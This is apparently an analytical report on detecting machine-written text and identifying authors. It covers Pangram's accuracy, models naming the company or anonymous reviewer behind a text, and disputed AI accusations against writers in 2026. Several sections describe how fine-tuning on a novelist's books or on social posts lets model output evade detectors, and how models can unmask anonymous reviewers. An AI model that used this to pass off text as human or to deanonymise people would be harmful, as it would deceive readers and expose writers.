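| Human | Human | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Machine | Human | 8% | 68% |
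| Human | Machine | 56% | 5% |
| Machine | Machine | 97% | 91% |

The 56 percent includes many human texts that a model had only polished.

IdeaLens's 91 percent detection rate shows that machine content is recognisable without its wording. The features that distinguish this content show that it tends to be generic. For example, a machine's review praised a speaker for qualities that any speaker might have, while a person's camera review noted that the memory card is out of reach when the camera is on a tripod. But Pangram and the best frontier models can recognise machine prose even when its content isn't generic, and they rarely flag a person's prose for having generic content.

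The evidence from human prose rests on 50 stories by 17 people. A detector that flags none of the 50 could still wrongly flag up to about 6 percent of similar stories. Rajendhran and colleagues think Pangram 4's four flags probably resulted from character names common in machine fiction, such as Mara, which the writers may have taken from the outlines. Weaker detectors seemed more easily misled, as four open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, flagged between 16 and 44 percent of the stories. The two studies are also not independent, since seven of the eight people behind *IdeaLens* worked on both.

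The stories do not show whether predictable wording triggers flags, because nobody reported how predictable the writers' sentences were. People who retell a plot in their own words, with occasional mistakes, probably write less predictably than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test therefore separates machine prose from unoriginal ideas but not from generic prose.

### Naming the company behind the model

A reader would have little basis for telling one company's models from another's if machine prose differed from human prose only in being more generic. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, using the same 25 prompts in each genre so that the writer could not be identified from the subject. Five models then tried to name the company behind each of the 2,542 texts.

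| Model asked | Correct on texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models | Correct on texts by the other eight companies' models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Claude Fable 5.2 was right about at least 99 percent of the texts from each of the three companies, which it could not have achieved by giving the same company's name every time. It was slightly less accurate on Claude's texts than on GPT's and Gemini's, so it was not simply recognising its own writing.

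A single measure of predictability could produce such results only if the three companies' texts fell into separate bands. If each company's scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages of neighbouring companies were one standard deviation apart, two cut-offs between the averages would sort about 59 percent of the texts correctly. Reaching 98 percent would require averages more than four standard deviations apart. The bands would also have to stay separate across stories, news and opinion pieces, which differ in predictability. The models much more likely used several characteristics at once.

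The models' explanations support this. Like the expert readers who recognised machine articles, the models cited particular habits. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and invented quotations. They also cited punctuation habits, none of which makes a text duller. GPT tends to leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks. But some of these habits would disappear if a student retyped the text or a website reformatted it, so part of the signal may be easy to remove.

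A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so the researchers also measured the texts directly with Burrows' Delta, a standard way of comparing writers' habits. It scores each writer on many features by how many standard deviations they are above or below average, then averages the sizes of the differences between two writers' scores. If one writer scores 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 on three features and another scores 0.4, −0.1 and 0, the differences are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the distance is 0.4. The researchers used the 150 most common words and 16 features of punctuation, sentences and layout. In all three genres, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own company.

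They then tested whether a shared dense style could explain the resemblances between newer models from different companies. Six measures of density, including a form of perplexity, explained on average only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in the features. Most of what distinguishes one writer from another in these texts therefore has little to do with perplexity or density, so the texts contain information beyond how generic they are, though not every detector necessarily uses it.

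The names are less reliable than the 98 percent suggests, because the models also attributed other companies' texts to the big companies. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 39 percent of the time when it named OpenAI and 51 percent of the time when it named Anthropic. Those figures depend on the mix of texts, since 21 of the 34 models that wrote them came from the other eight companies. The answers would be right more often in a classroom where nearly everyone uses ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

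Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93 percent of the texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but none of those by the later Kimi K3. It nearly always named Claude instead. Desai and colleagues cite a report by US agencies that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from a Claude model. If so, Kimi K3 learned Claude's style, and Fable 5.2 identified the source of that style but not which company's model wrote the text.

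Exact versions were much harder to identify. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, usually choosing an older model from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 still recognised the companies behind GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it, about 95 and 99 percent of the time. A company's style therefore seems to persist across versions, which would help a detector catch text from new models. The style also carries over into other languages. On opinion pieces in seven languages besides English, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified which of the three big companies' models wrote the text 98 percent of the time.

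### Naming the person

The strongest evidence that authorship can be read from a text comes from anonymous peer reviews. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, received 15,136 reviews from 3,342 reviewers in 2020 and never published them, so the models could not have memorised who wrote each one. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study and one of the conference's programme chairs that year, ran the models on these reviews with an ethics board's approval.

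Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5 percent of the reviews, or 50.2 percent if the name had to match exactly. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right reviewer for 48.8 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3 percent. A random pick from the full list of reviewers would be correct about once in 3,300 attempts, and the models did not have that list. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Claude Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy from 55 to 76 percent. The maximum possible was 84 percent, because some reviewers had chosen not to appear on the public list.

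The models may have recognised a reviewer's research interests more than the writing. To test this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the title and abstract of a paper and asked who had reviewed it. It was right for 2 percent of 789 published reviews, compared with 28 percent when it saw the review. Knowing the topic helped much more in identifying who wrote a paper. For 34 new papers on language technology, the model named one of the authors 12 percent of the time from five keywords, 53 percent from the title and abstract, and 76 percent from the full text.

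Some reviewers cite their own work, which is an obvious clue to who they are. Claude Fable 5.2 identified 80 percent of the reviewers who did so and 17 percent of those who did not. But only 106 of 1,559 published reviews contained such a citation.

Rewording a text should hide its style but keep its content. After Gemini 4 Argon reworded 398 private reviews contributed by six people, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the writer fell from 41 to about 16 percent. For papers it fell only from 35 to 31 percent. Opus 5.5 seems to recognise reviewers by their wording, but paper authors by what they write about.

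These results show that a text can contain information about who wrote it, but not that a model can identify every author. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate its familiarity with various authors from their names alone. It then identified 92 percent of the stories by authors it rated as very familiar, 20 percent of those by moderately familiar authors, and none of the 91 by unfamiliar authors.

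Measures that do not rely on a model's own rating show the same pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit forum over a year, but 2 percent of those by people who had not posted there. It named the writer of 4 percent of stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, and of every story by people with more than 10,000 ratings there.

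### Recognising a human without knowing which one

A model can recognise a text as human without being familiar with its writer. Claude Opus 5.5 could not name the author of any of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it, but it classified the prose of recent stories as human or machine-written almost perfectly, including stories by people. Naming a writer requires knowledge of that person's habits or interests, while recognising a text as human may only require familiarity with how the common chatbots write and seeing that the text does not fit.

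Pangram's *When Will AI Become Undetectable?* (2026) likewise argues that detection is a problem of identifying authors, because even a very capable model "is still a single author making decisions". Pangram has an interest in saying that its product will keep working, but the results for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI support the comparison. Their models write enormous amounts of text in fairly stable styles, so a detector can learn those styles from many examples. The label "human" covers billions of people who share no single style, and the detector has never encountered most of them.

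This asymmetry matters to a student accused of using a chatbot. The detector has no record of how she writes, so the success with famous novelists and prolific reviewers does not help her if her writing habits are close to a machine's, as Garland supposes some students' are.

The prompt also assumes that a person wrote the text, because it asks for a human author. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 45 percent of the published reviews that Pangram classed as human and 3.5 percent of those it classed as machine-written. The gap gives some independent support to Pangram's labels, since a machine-written review should contain few traces of the person who signed it. It is not conclusive, because reviewers who rely on chatbots may also be less well known and so harder to name.

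A model that has learned how someone writes can also imitate them. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and forum, then asked it who had written the comments. For 74 (45 percent) of the 166 users it had knowledge of and could identify from real comments, it recognised the style but wrongly named the user as the author of at least one imitation.

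## Machine text written in the style of a particular novelist

Developers can train a language model to write like a particular novelist. If the imitation is distinctive, a detector that recognises machine authorship should still flag it, while one that recognises only generic writing should not. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) produced such text in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Trained creative writers preferred it to imitations by their peers, and the detector Pangram flagged 3 percent of it.

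### Prompted and fine-tuned imitations

The study used 50 authors with recognisable styles, including Ernest Hemingway, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each author, three people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each wrote a passage of up to 450 words. All six received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a real passage whose content they had to cover. The human writers came from a group of 28, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing.

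Chakrabarty and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the author's text. They left the passage that the copy would later have to imitate out of the training data. The number of books varied by author, with two for Tony Tulathimutte and 22 for Haruki Murakami.

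Readers saw a human and a machine version side by side, without labels, and chose one. When judging style, they also saw the author's original passage. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited online from Britain and the United States.

The table shows how often each group chose the machine version and how many machine versions each detector flagged. The readers' figures for prompted models are averages over the three models.

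| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer in style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| Flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| Flagged by GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

In judgements of style after fine-tuning, the experts chose the machine version 74 percent of the time and the human one 26 percent, or about 2.9 times as often. The paper's headline figures look more dramatic, such as the odds ratio of 8.16 for this result, because each comparison enters the calculation twice, once for each text, which squares the ratio.

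One human imitation of Tulathimutte appeared in both kinds of comparison. All three experts preferred it to the prompted GPT-4o version, and two of them complained about a simile involving overcooked spaghetti. All three preferred the fine-tuned version to the human imitation, mainly because they found the machine's narrative voice stronger. Even so, Tulathimutte was the hardest author to imitate. Across both groups of readers, the machine version won on style 18 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for Roxane Gay.

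These preferences concern short imitations of somebody else's style, so they do not show that readers would choose a machine's novel over one a person wrote in their own voice. They also rest on only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, and the general readers agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance. But the experts agreed moderately well, and their verdict is good evidence that the fine-tuned text was not the usual dull machine prose. The study reports no perplexity figures, so it is unknown whether the text was also less predictable to a language model.

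### Other explanations for the missed text

The 3 percent is one excerpt out of 30, so Pangram's true detection rate for such text could be as high as about 17 percent, still far below the 97 percent for prompted text. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human imitations.

The choice of model does not explain the drop. Pangram missed at most five of the 150 prompted excerpts, so it must have caught at least 45 of the 50 written by ordinary GPT-4o. Sampling temperature doesn't explain it either, since all the models ran at the same default setting.

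Copying is a more serious possibility, because a detector would be right to pass sentences that a novelist wrote. *Fine tuning LLMs to expand on summaries unearths pretraining texts* describes work by Xinyue Liu and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on a very similar task reproduced substantial portions of books from their training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for this and replaced any excerpt that repeated the original passage word for word. Among the excerpts they kept, the imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro had the most overlap, with phrases from his own books making up 10.2 percent of the words. The imitations of five authors had no overlap, and Pangram must have passed at least four of those five, because it flagged only one excerpt in total.

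Some of the overlap probably came from the instructions, because Colson Whitehead's original passage, the fine-tuned version and one of the human imitations all open with "Valentine Farm is a delusion." The check covered only books by the imitated author, so it could have missed phrases copied from other writers, but large-scale copying seems unlikely.

After the fine-tuned models wrote the excerpts, ordinary GPT-4o corrected grammar and awkward wording. If this editing had any effect, it should have made the excerpts easier to recognise as machine text.

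### How much of the preference ran through clichés

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal in preferences to the removal of machine habits, particularly clichés. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the association between Pangram's score for a text and the experts' willingness to choose it is explained by a third variable.

The researchers first measured cliché density, the percentage of a text's words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers separately judged whether each one was a cliché. A phrase counted only if both accepted it. A 400-word excerpt with 20 words in clichés would have a density of 5 percent.

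Next they looked for features that predicted Pangram's score, including cliché density, variation in sentence length and the proportions of different parts of speech. They then used the score and the features that predicted it to predict the experts' choices. If experts avoid high-scoring texts partly because of clichés, the score should matter less once the calculation includes cliché density.

Suppose that raising the score from 0 to 1 lowers the log odds of an expert choosing the text by 2. Suppose also that cliché density is 4 percentage points higher in texts scoring 1 than in texts scoring 0, and that among texts with equal scores, each additional percentage point lowers the log odds by 0.08. Clichés then account for a drop of 4 × 0.08 = 0.32, which is 16 percent of the total drop.

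Clichés accounted for 16.4 percent of the experts' tendency to avoid prompted text that detectors scored highly, and three stylistic features together accounted for 25.4 percent. After fine-tuning, the share explained by clichés was 1.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis covers only the experts because general readers did not avoid high-scoring text.

When the models were only prompted, clichés explained 16.4 percent of the association between Pangram's score and the experts' choices, leaving about five-sixths of it to other factors. The 16.4 percent does not measure how much of the reversal clichés explain.

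The association between Pangram scores and experts' preferences is weak evidence about detectability. Pangram scored nearly all the human texts close to 0 and nearly all the prompted machine texts close to 1, so the score was almost a label for the author. Finding that experts avoided high-scoring texts is therefore much the same as finding that they preferred the human versions. Readers never saw the scores, and their preference could have come from any difference between the two kinds of text, such as the machine's habit of explaining its own point.

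The fall in the mediated share to 1.3 percent is also weak evidence. After fine-tuning, almost every text scored near 0, so there was hardly any variation in the score for clichés to explain. The share could have fallen this far even if the fine-tuned texts were full of clichés. An experiment that added clichés to some copies of a text and removed them from others would directly measure their effect on readers and detectors.

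### Clichés or the manner of an assistant

A sceptic can take the missed excerpts as proof that Pangram had only ever recognised clichéd prose, and so failed when a machine wrote well. Or Pangram may have learned to recognise the habits that developers instil when they turn a raw model into a chatbot. Fine-tuning on a novelist's books would replace many of those habits. If so, the habits are a real sign of machine origin, but a machine can write without them.

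Both accounts predict that Pangram would flag the prompted text and miss the fine-tuned text. They differ on other kinds of writing:

| Text | If the detector recognises clichés | If it recognises the assistant manner |
|---|---|---|
| Clichéd, by a person | flags it | passes it |
| Clichéd, by a model without the assistant manner | flags it | passes it |
| Free of clichés, by an assistant | passes it | flags it |

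The study offers one piece of evidence for the cliché account. Across all 330 excerpts, cliché density correlated at 0.60 with Pangram's score. But the excerpts include both human and machine texts, so the correlation could arise simply because assistants use more clichés than people do. A correlation within only the human excerpts, or only the prompted ones, would be more informative.

Evidence from human writing favours the view that detectors recognise machine authorship, not only generic writing. Pangram classified as human all the human-written résumés in the audit by Jabarian and Imas, and nearly all the stories that people wrote from machine-made plots. Nobody counted the clichés in these texts, but résumés are full of stock phrases, so a detector that relied on clichés should have wrongly flagged some of them.

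*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compared assistants with their base models, which lack assistant training, on the same openings. Pangram flagged 98.5 percent of the assistants' text and 9.2 percent of the base models' text. GPTZero flagged 84.5 percent and 2.9 percent. The researchers had discarded incoherent base-model text, so incoherence does not explain the base models' low rates.

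The same study measured how much each text repeated existing writing. For every word, the researchers found the longest phrase that started there and also appeared in a large collection of text from before 2023, then averaged the lengths of these phrases. Base models repeated more existing text than assistants did in all five kinds of writing tested. If detectors flagged recycled phrases, they should have flagged the base models' text more often. However, Lu and colleagues found that assistant training made text less original on a related measure, and neither measure isolates clichés, which the base models may have used less often.

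The human examples used for fine-tuning don't have to be literary. In *When Detection Fails*, GPT-4o became much harder to detect after training on ordinary social media posts about controversial subjects. This suggests that machine text can pass as human without being well written, though informal posts may contain few of the clichés common in chatbot prose.

Assistant training also leaves marks unrelated to clichés. *SurfacePrint* (2026) describes a detector that relies on typography and formatting. Across five families of open models, its average AUROC was 0.771 for base models and 0.917 for their assistant versions. Only Llama 2, from 2023, showed no increase, and its chat format added little structure. The frontier models that named the company behind a text also listed punctuation habits among their clues.

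Together these results make the assistant account more plausible, at least for Pangram. A decisive test would fine-tune a model on clichéd human writing, such as formulaic genre novels, and check that its output was as clichéd as a chatbot's. If Pangram flagged both the output and the novels, it would be responding to clichés. If it flagged neither, but still flagged assistant text after an editor had removed the clichés, it would be responding to the assistant manner. No published study appears to have done this.

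### Machine origin without the assistant manner

Recognising the style of AI assistants is different from recognising that a machine wrote the text. Fine-tuned GPT-4o is as much a machine as the ordinary version, so the 3 percent result shows that the tested version of Pangram did not detect machine authorship itself.

Other traces of machine origin may remain. The typographic detector did better than chance on text from base models, although leftover layout in the human texts could explain part of that. The detector in *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, which measures how predictability varies within a text, rarely made mistakes in its base-model test. A detector trained on novelist imitations might also recognise them, and Pangram's failure does not rule this out.

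A Pangram flag is therefore more trustworthy than a pass. Suppose people wrote half of a large set of passages, prompted models wrote the other half, and Pangram performed as it did in this study. It would pass all the human passages and 3 percent of the machine ones, so 97 percent of the passages it passed would be human. If fine-tuned models wrote the machine half instead, Pangram would pass 97 percent of that half, and only 51 percent of the passages it passed would be human. In both cases, every passage it flagged would be machine-written. For this reason, Chakrabarty's *AI-slop, GrantaGate and Bad Writing* still treats a Pangram flag as confirmation that a story is machine-written.

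### Later tests

Later work supports the preference findings more than it tests the detection result. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts preferred the human version in 82.7 percent of cases when the model was prompted, and the machine version in 62 percent when it was fine-tuned. This is the same experiment with an earlier panel of 131 general readers, so it is not a replication. The experts' percentages are higher than those above, probably because they count the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual votes.

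Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54 percent of more than 86,000 readers preferred machine-written passages, but this is again evidence about taste rather than detection. By contrast, *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (2025) studies detectors misled by imitations of particular writers, such as a small Llama model's imitation of Mark Twain.

The 3 percent figure may no longer hold, because Pangram has released several new versions since the study. *Frontier models need only one text* reports a high detection rate for version 4.1, but that rate is an average over a broad collection and does not show how the detector would handle a model fine-tuned on one novelist. There appears to be no published test on such text of version 4 or 4.1, or of the frontier models that now match Pangram on ordinary documents.

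The answer matters for research that uses Pangram to measure how much fiction is AI-generated. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* ran whole books through version 3.3, which divides each chapter into short passages. A book counts as having substantial AI text if Pangram flags more than a quarter of its passages, and light AI text if it flags at least one passage but no more than a quarter. If version 3.3 flagged 3 percent of the passages in a novel written entirely by a fine-tuned model, the novel would count as having light AI text.

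## Disputed verdicts on single texts in 2026

In July 2026 a reader accused the American essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a post from about a year earlier, pointing to a section of about 300 words on Ta-Nehisi Coates. Pangram rated the section 100 percent AI-written, with high confidence. DeBoer, who says that no language model writes or edits anything he publishes, then submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram rated it 100 percent human, again with high confidence. When he broke the flagged section into pieces, Pangram rated those 100 percent human as well. DeBoer (2026) reports these results in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* and calls them contradictory.

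At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, whoever wrote the section, because the same text cannot be both entirely machine-written and entirely human-written. If deBoer's account is true, the verdict of machine authorship was wrong.

### How one passage can get three verdicts

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, replied the next day. According to the technology newsletter techtrenches.dev, he said version 3.3 divides a text into segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and judges each as a unit. If a model wrote 50 words of a 200-word segment, the detector may label all 200 as AI. Spero called this "not ideal" and said changes were coming.

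A 300-word passage submitted alone fits into one segment, so a single score from 0 to 1 decides the result. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) describes a score of up to 0.25 as human and 0.75 or more as AI, with two grades of AI assistance in between. If the same passage is part of a 5,000-word essay, which makes between 14 and 33 segments, a boundary may fall in the middle of it, leaving each half in a segment with the paragraphs next to it.

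A simplified detector shows how this can change the verdict. Suppose it adds up evidence as log odds, the logarithm of the odds that a machine wrote the text, and starts at −4.5 because its makers want to avoid false positives. Each half of the passage contains a few machine-like phrases that together add 3, and a neighbouring paragraph contains signs of human writing that subtract 2.

| Text in the segment | Log odds | Score | Label |
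|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | −4.5 + 3 + 3 = 1.5 | 0.82 | AI |
| Half the passage | −4.5 + 3 = −1.5 | 0.18 | human |
| Half the passage and a neighbouring paragraph | −4.5 + 3 − 2 = −3.5 | 0.03 | human |

Neither half contains enough evidence for a flag, but the two together do. Pangram's calculation is far more complicated, but any detector that combines evidence and applies a threshold can behave this way.

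Dilution alone would not explain why the whole essay scored zero percent AI. The passage makes up 6 percent of the essay, so the score should have been about 6 percent if Pangram had still flagged it there. A change in where the detector divided the text could have removed the flag, and so could a later processing step. Pangram says that version 3.1 scores overlapping windows of a long text, looks more closely at the places where the label changes, then merges windows with similar results and removes outliers. One suspicious passage among 4,700 words of deBoer's ordinary prose might count as an outlier. Version 3.3.1 changed how the detector divides texts of more than 450 words, so the details may have differed in July.

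If one author wrote the whole text, it is reasonable to use the surrounding paragraphs as evidence about a passage. They are misleading when somebody has pasted machine text into their own. DeBoer reports that he could get Pangram to pass AI text by embedding it in human text, and to flag human text by embedding it in AI text.

The label "high confidence" is harder to defend. The verdict changed when the text began and ended at different points, and a user would expect a high-confidence verdict to stay the same.

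### What the percentage measures

The percentage in a verdict such as "100% AI" is supposed to be the share of the text that a machine wrote, deBoer points out, and Pangram reports its confidence separately. Many people still read "100% AI" as certainty that a machine wrote the text. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) gives the example of a ten-page paper scored at 30 percent, which probably means about three pages resemble a model's writing.

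Even that reading is only approximate, because the company calculates the share by dividing the number of flagged segments by the total number of segments. Suppose a 1,000-word article has five 200-word segments, each containing 50 words written by a model. If the detector flags every segment, the article scores 100 percent, although a model wrote only a quarter of it. If those 250 words were all together, the detector might flag one or two segments, and the article would score 20 or 40 percent.

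DeBoer also finds it suspicious that so many results are exactly 0 or 100 percent. Short texts explain part of this, since a text with only one segment can only score 0 or 100. He objects to using Pangram as "a one-shot gotcha machine", but he does not tell people to stop using it.

### Accusations against prize-winners and a ghostwriter

Most public disputes in 2026 began with a score that somebody posted online. In May, X users accused Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer, of using AI for "The Serpent in the Grove", which had just won a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Pangram rated the story 100 percent AI-generated. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, then talked to all five regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It did not use detectors, partly because the writers had not consented to having unpublished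 work uploaded. Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories. Nazir later won the overall prize, though the magazine *Granta* ended its partnership with the competition (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

Pangram had scanned every regional winner since 2012 and flagged three of the five from 2026. If the foundation is right, all three flags were false positives. Emily (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects that the company published this scan under the headline "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction" with only its own scores as evidence. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that the Caine Prize for African Writing also cleared its 2026 winner, Simbarashe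 Kundizeza, after interviews and an analysis of draft metadata.

In September an anonymous account on X cited Pangram to claim that AI had written almost all of *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien and a contender for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. Orélien denies the claim and told the newspaper *Libération* that he was putting together a file with his publishers to disprove it. Beaufils (2026) sees the accusation as racist and political, and writes in *Du nom que l'on donne aux "affaires"* that event organisers had already cancelled Orélien's appearances.

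NPR reported a less public case. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it herself. The client told NPR that she chose another writer for experience and fit, not because of the scores. The computer scientist Callison-Burch suggested that Janelle Shane's book was predictable because models had been trained on it, but notes that this explanation cannot apply to an unpublished sample. The sample's style could still have caused the flag.

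Outsiders do not know how these texts were written, so they cannot confidently count any of these cases for or against a detector. But drafts and dated files offer evidence that no detector has, since a detector receives only the finished text.

### The Moby-Dick figure

A report that Pangram had put 44 percent of *Moby-Dick* "on the AI side" was based on combined results from separate scans. Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, explains that the novel was too long for a single scan, so he and his client cut it into blocks and added up the results. The figure looked like a decisive failure by the detector because nobody disputes who wrote the novel, but Brinsa says that the block sizes, the boundaries and the method of addition all affect it, and that Pangram never gave the whole book a score of 44 percent.

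The boundaries are unlikely to explain so large a figure on their own, though deBoer's test makes it plausible that they mattered. Other tests also used excerpts and found almost no errors. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 1,000 excerpts from old novels in the audit by Jabarian and Imas. The moderator of a romance-reading community bought 45 old books that had no digital edition, scanned them and submitted all 2.9 million words to Pangram. Very Fine Print's *Scanning for Pangram errors* reports that Pangram labelled four of the 8,029 segments as AI-written or AI-assisted, and that all four contained tables that the text-recognition software had wrongly inserted. Somebody would need to repeat Brinsa's scans with the same blocks and the same version of Pangram to find out what went wrong.

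### Substack's scanning button

On 21 July, two days after deBoer's article, the newsletter platform Substack gave its readers a button that runs Pangram. It works on posts, notes, comments and replies of more than 100 words published from that day on. Only the reader who runs the scan sees the result, a percentage, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*. Writers can scan their own drafts, add a statement about how they work and report a scan they consider wrong. They can also switch detection off for a post, but readers then see the words "AI detection unavailable", which some may take as an admission of AI use.

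Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, argues that readers give writers their attention because they expect a person's thoughts, and that writers who pass off a chatbot's text as their own, which he calls "Claudefishing", break this understanding. Best does not object to AI as such, and accepts that Pangram cannot tell how much care went into a piece. A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that the scores do not affect how the platform recommends posts (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*). Spero asked CJR why he should read a newsletter that its author had not bothered to write (*Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future*, 2026).

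Many of the objections concern mistakes. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter, told her followers that one false accusation could ruin a reputation almost irreversibly. Spero compares detectors to airport scanners, which people can also fool. Techtrenches.dev answers that an airport scanner alerts an officer, who opens the bag before anything happens to the traveller, whereas a Substack score goes straight to a reader. This is a good objection to the design, because a writer who reports a bad scan still cannot recall screenshots of it.

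The 100-word minimum adds to the problem, because Pangram makes more mistakes on short texts. The strongest evidence for Pangram comes from longer texts. Techtrenches.dev cites a Belgian study that found no false positives on 40 academic papers by second-language writers, each at least 4,000 words long, and notes that nobody has run the same test on 150-word posts.

Hybrid Horizons, a newsletter whose author openly writes with AI, objects even to an accurate detector. It argues that a correct score shows how the sentences were produced, but readers will treat it as a verdict on the writer's honesty, and a percentage will outweigh any written explanation. The same essay predicts that writers will leave their prose rough to look human. Some already do. McGraw has given up em dashes and leaves out commas, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who has rewritten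 his own sentences hoping to get them past the detector.

Others expect the button to stop working. The developer Perry Metzger argues that any available detector can be used to train a model that evades it. The fine-tuned imitations of novelists make this plausible, although few people who post chatbot text are likely to train such a model. The button may work well on text from the rest, and Substack's argument is strongest for that text.

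### How often a flag is right

As in Schnell's example of the 10,000 students, the reliability of a flag depends on how common machine text is. Let *m* be the share of texts that a machine wrote, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

probability that a flag is right = *m* × *d* / (*m* × *d* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

Suppose machines wrote 1 percent of a million texts, and a detector catches 97 percent of those, about the rate Pangram 4.1 achieved in *Frontier models need only one text*. The detector flags 9,700 of the 10,000 machine texts. If its false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000, the figure Spero gives for Pangram, it also flags 99 of the 990,000 human texts, and about 99 percent of its flags are correct. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 100, it flags 9,900 human texts, and only about half of its flags are correct.

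The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures. The middle column uses the rate that Masrour and colleagues report for human poems, 0.49 percent.

| Share of texts by machines | Flags right at 1 in 10,000 | Flags right at 0.49% | Flags right at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 17% | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 67% | 49% |
| 20% | 99.96% | 98% | 96% |

The bottom row roughly matches Substack, if Pangram's own scan is right that about 22 percent of posts there are AI-generated or AI-assisted.

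In the example with 1 percent machine text, 99 of the 9,799 flagged texts are human, or about 1 in 100, even though the false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000. Very Fine Print mistakes that rate for the chance that a flagged text is human. The difference between the two is also why Pangram calls an accuracy of 98 percent "egregiously bad" in this field. If only 1 percent of texts came from machines, a detector with 98 percent accuracy on both human and machine texts would be wrong in two out of three flags.

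Results from several detectors, such as those McGraw's client used, strengthen the case only if the detectors make different mistakes. Detectors often shared mistakes in 2023, when all seven tested wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. Newer detectors may share fewer. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, neither of the two pages that Pangram 4 wrongly flagged was among the 1,593 that an open detector flagged, but two errors are too few to show that the detectors err independently.

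The formula also assumes that each text was written entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. In December, Spero warned users against treating Pangram as perfectly accurate. It was 65.17 percent accurate on texts that mix human and machine writing, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *팬그램 CEO, 사람 글 오탐은 1만 건에 1건이지만 혼합 글은 65.17%만 맞혔다*. NPR cites a study in which Pangram detected AI use in 37 of 40 mixed papers. The two figures may measure different things, since detecting some AI use is easier than labelling a mixed text correctly.

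### Searching until something is flagged

A low error rate protects a writer less when a critic scans many passages. If the false-positive rate is 0.02 percent and errors are independent, scanning 1,000 human-written passages has about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one false flag (1 − 0.9998^1,000). For poems, at a rate of 0.49 percent, the chance is over 99 percent. A critic who publishes only a flagged passage and omits the rest can make an ordinary error look like proof of machine authorship.

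A 5,000-word essay contains 4,701 passages of 300 words that could be tried on a detector, if each may start at any word. But neighbouring passages share 299 words and will nearly always get the same verdict, so they are not 4,701 independent tests.

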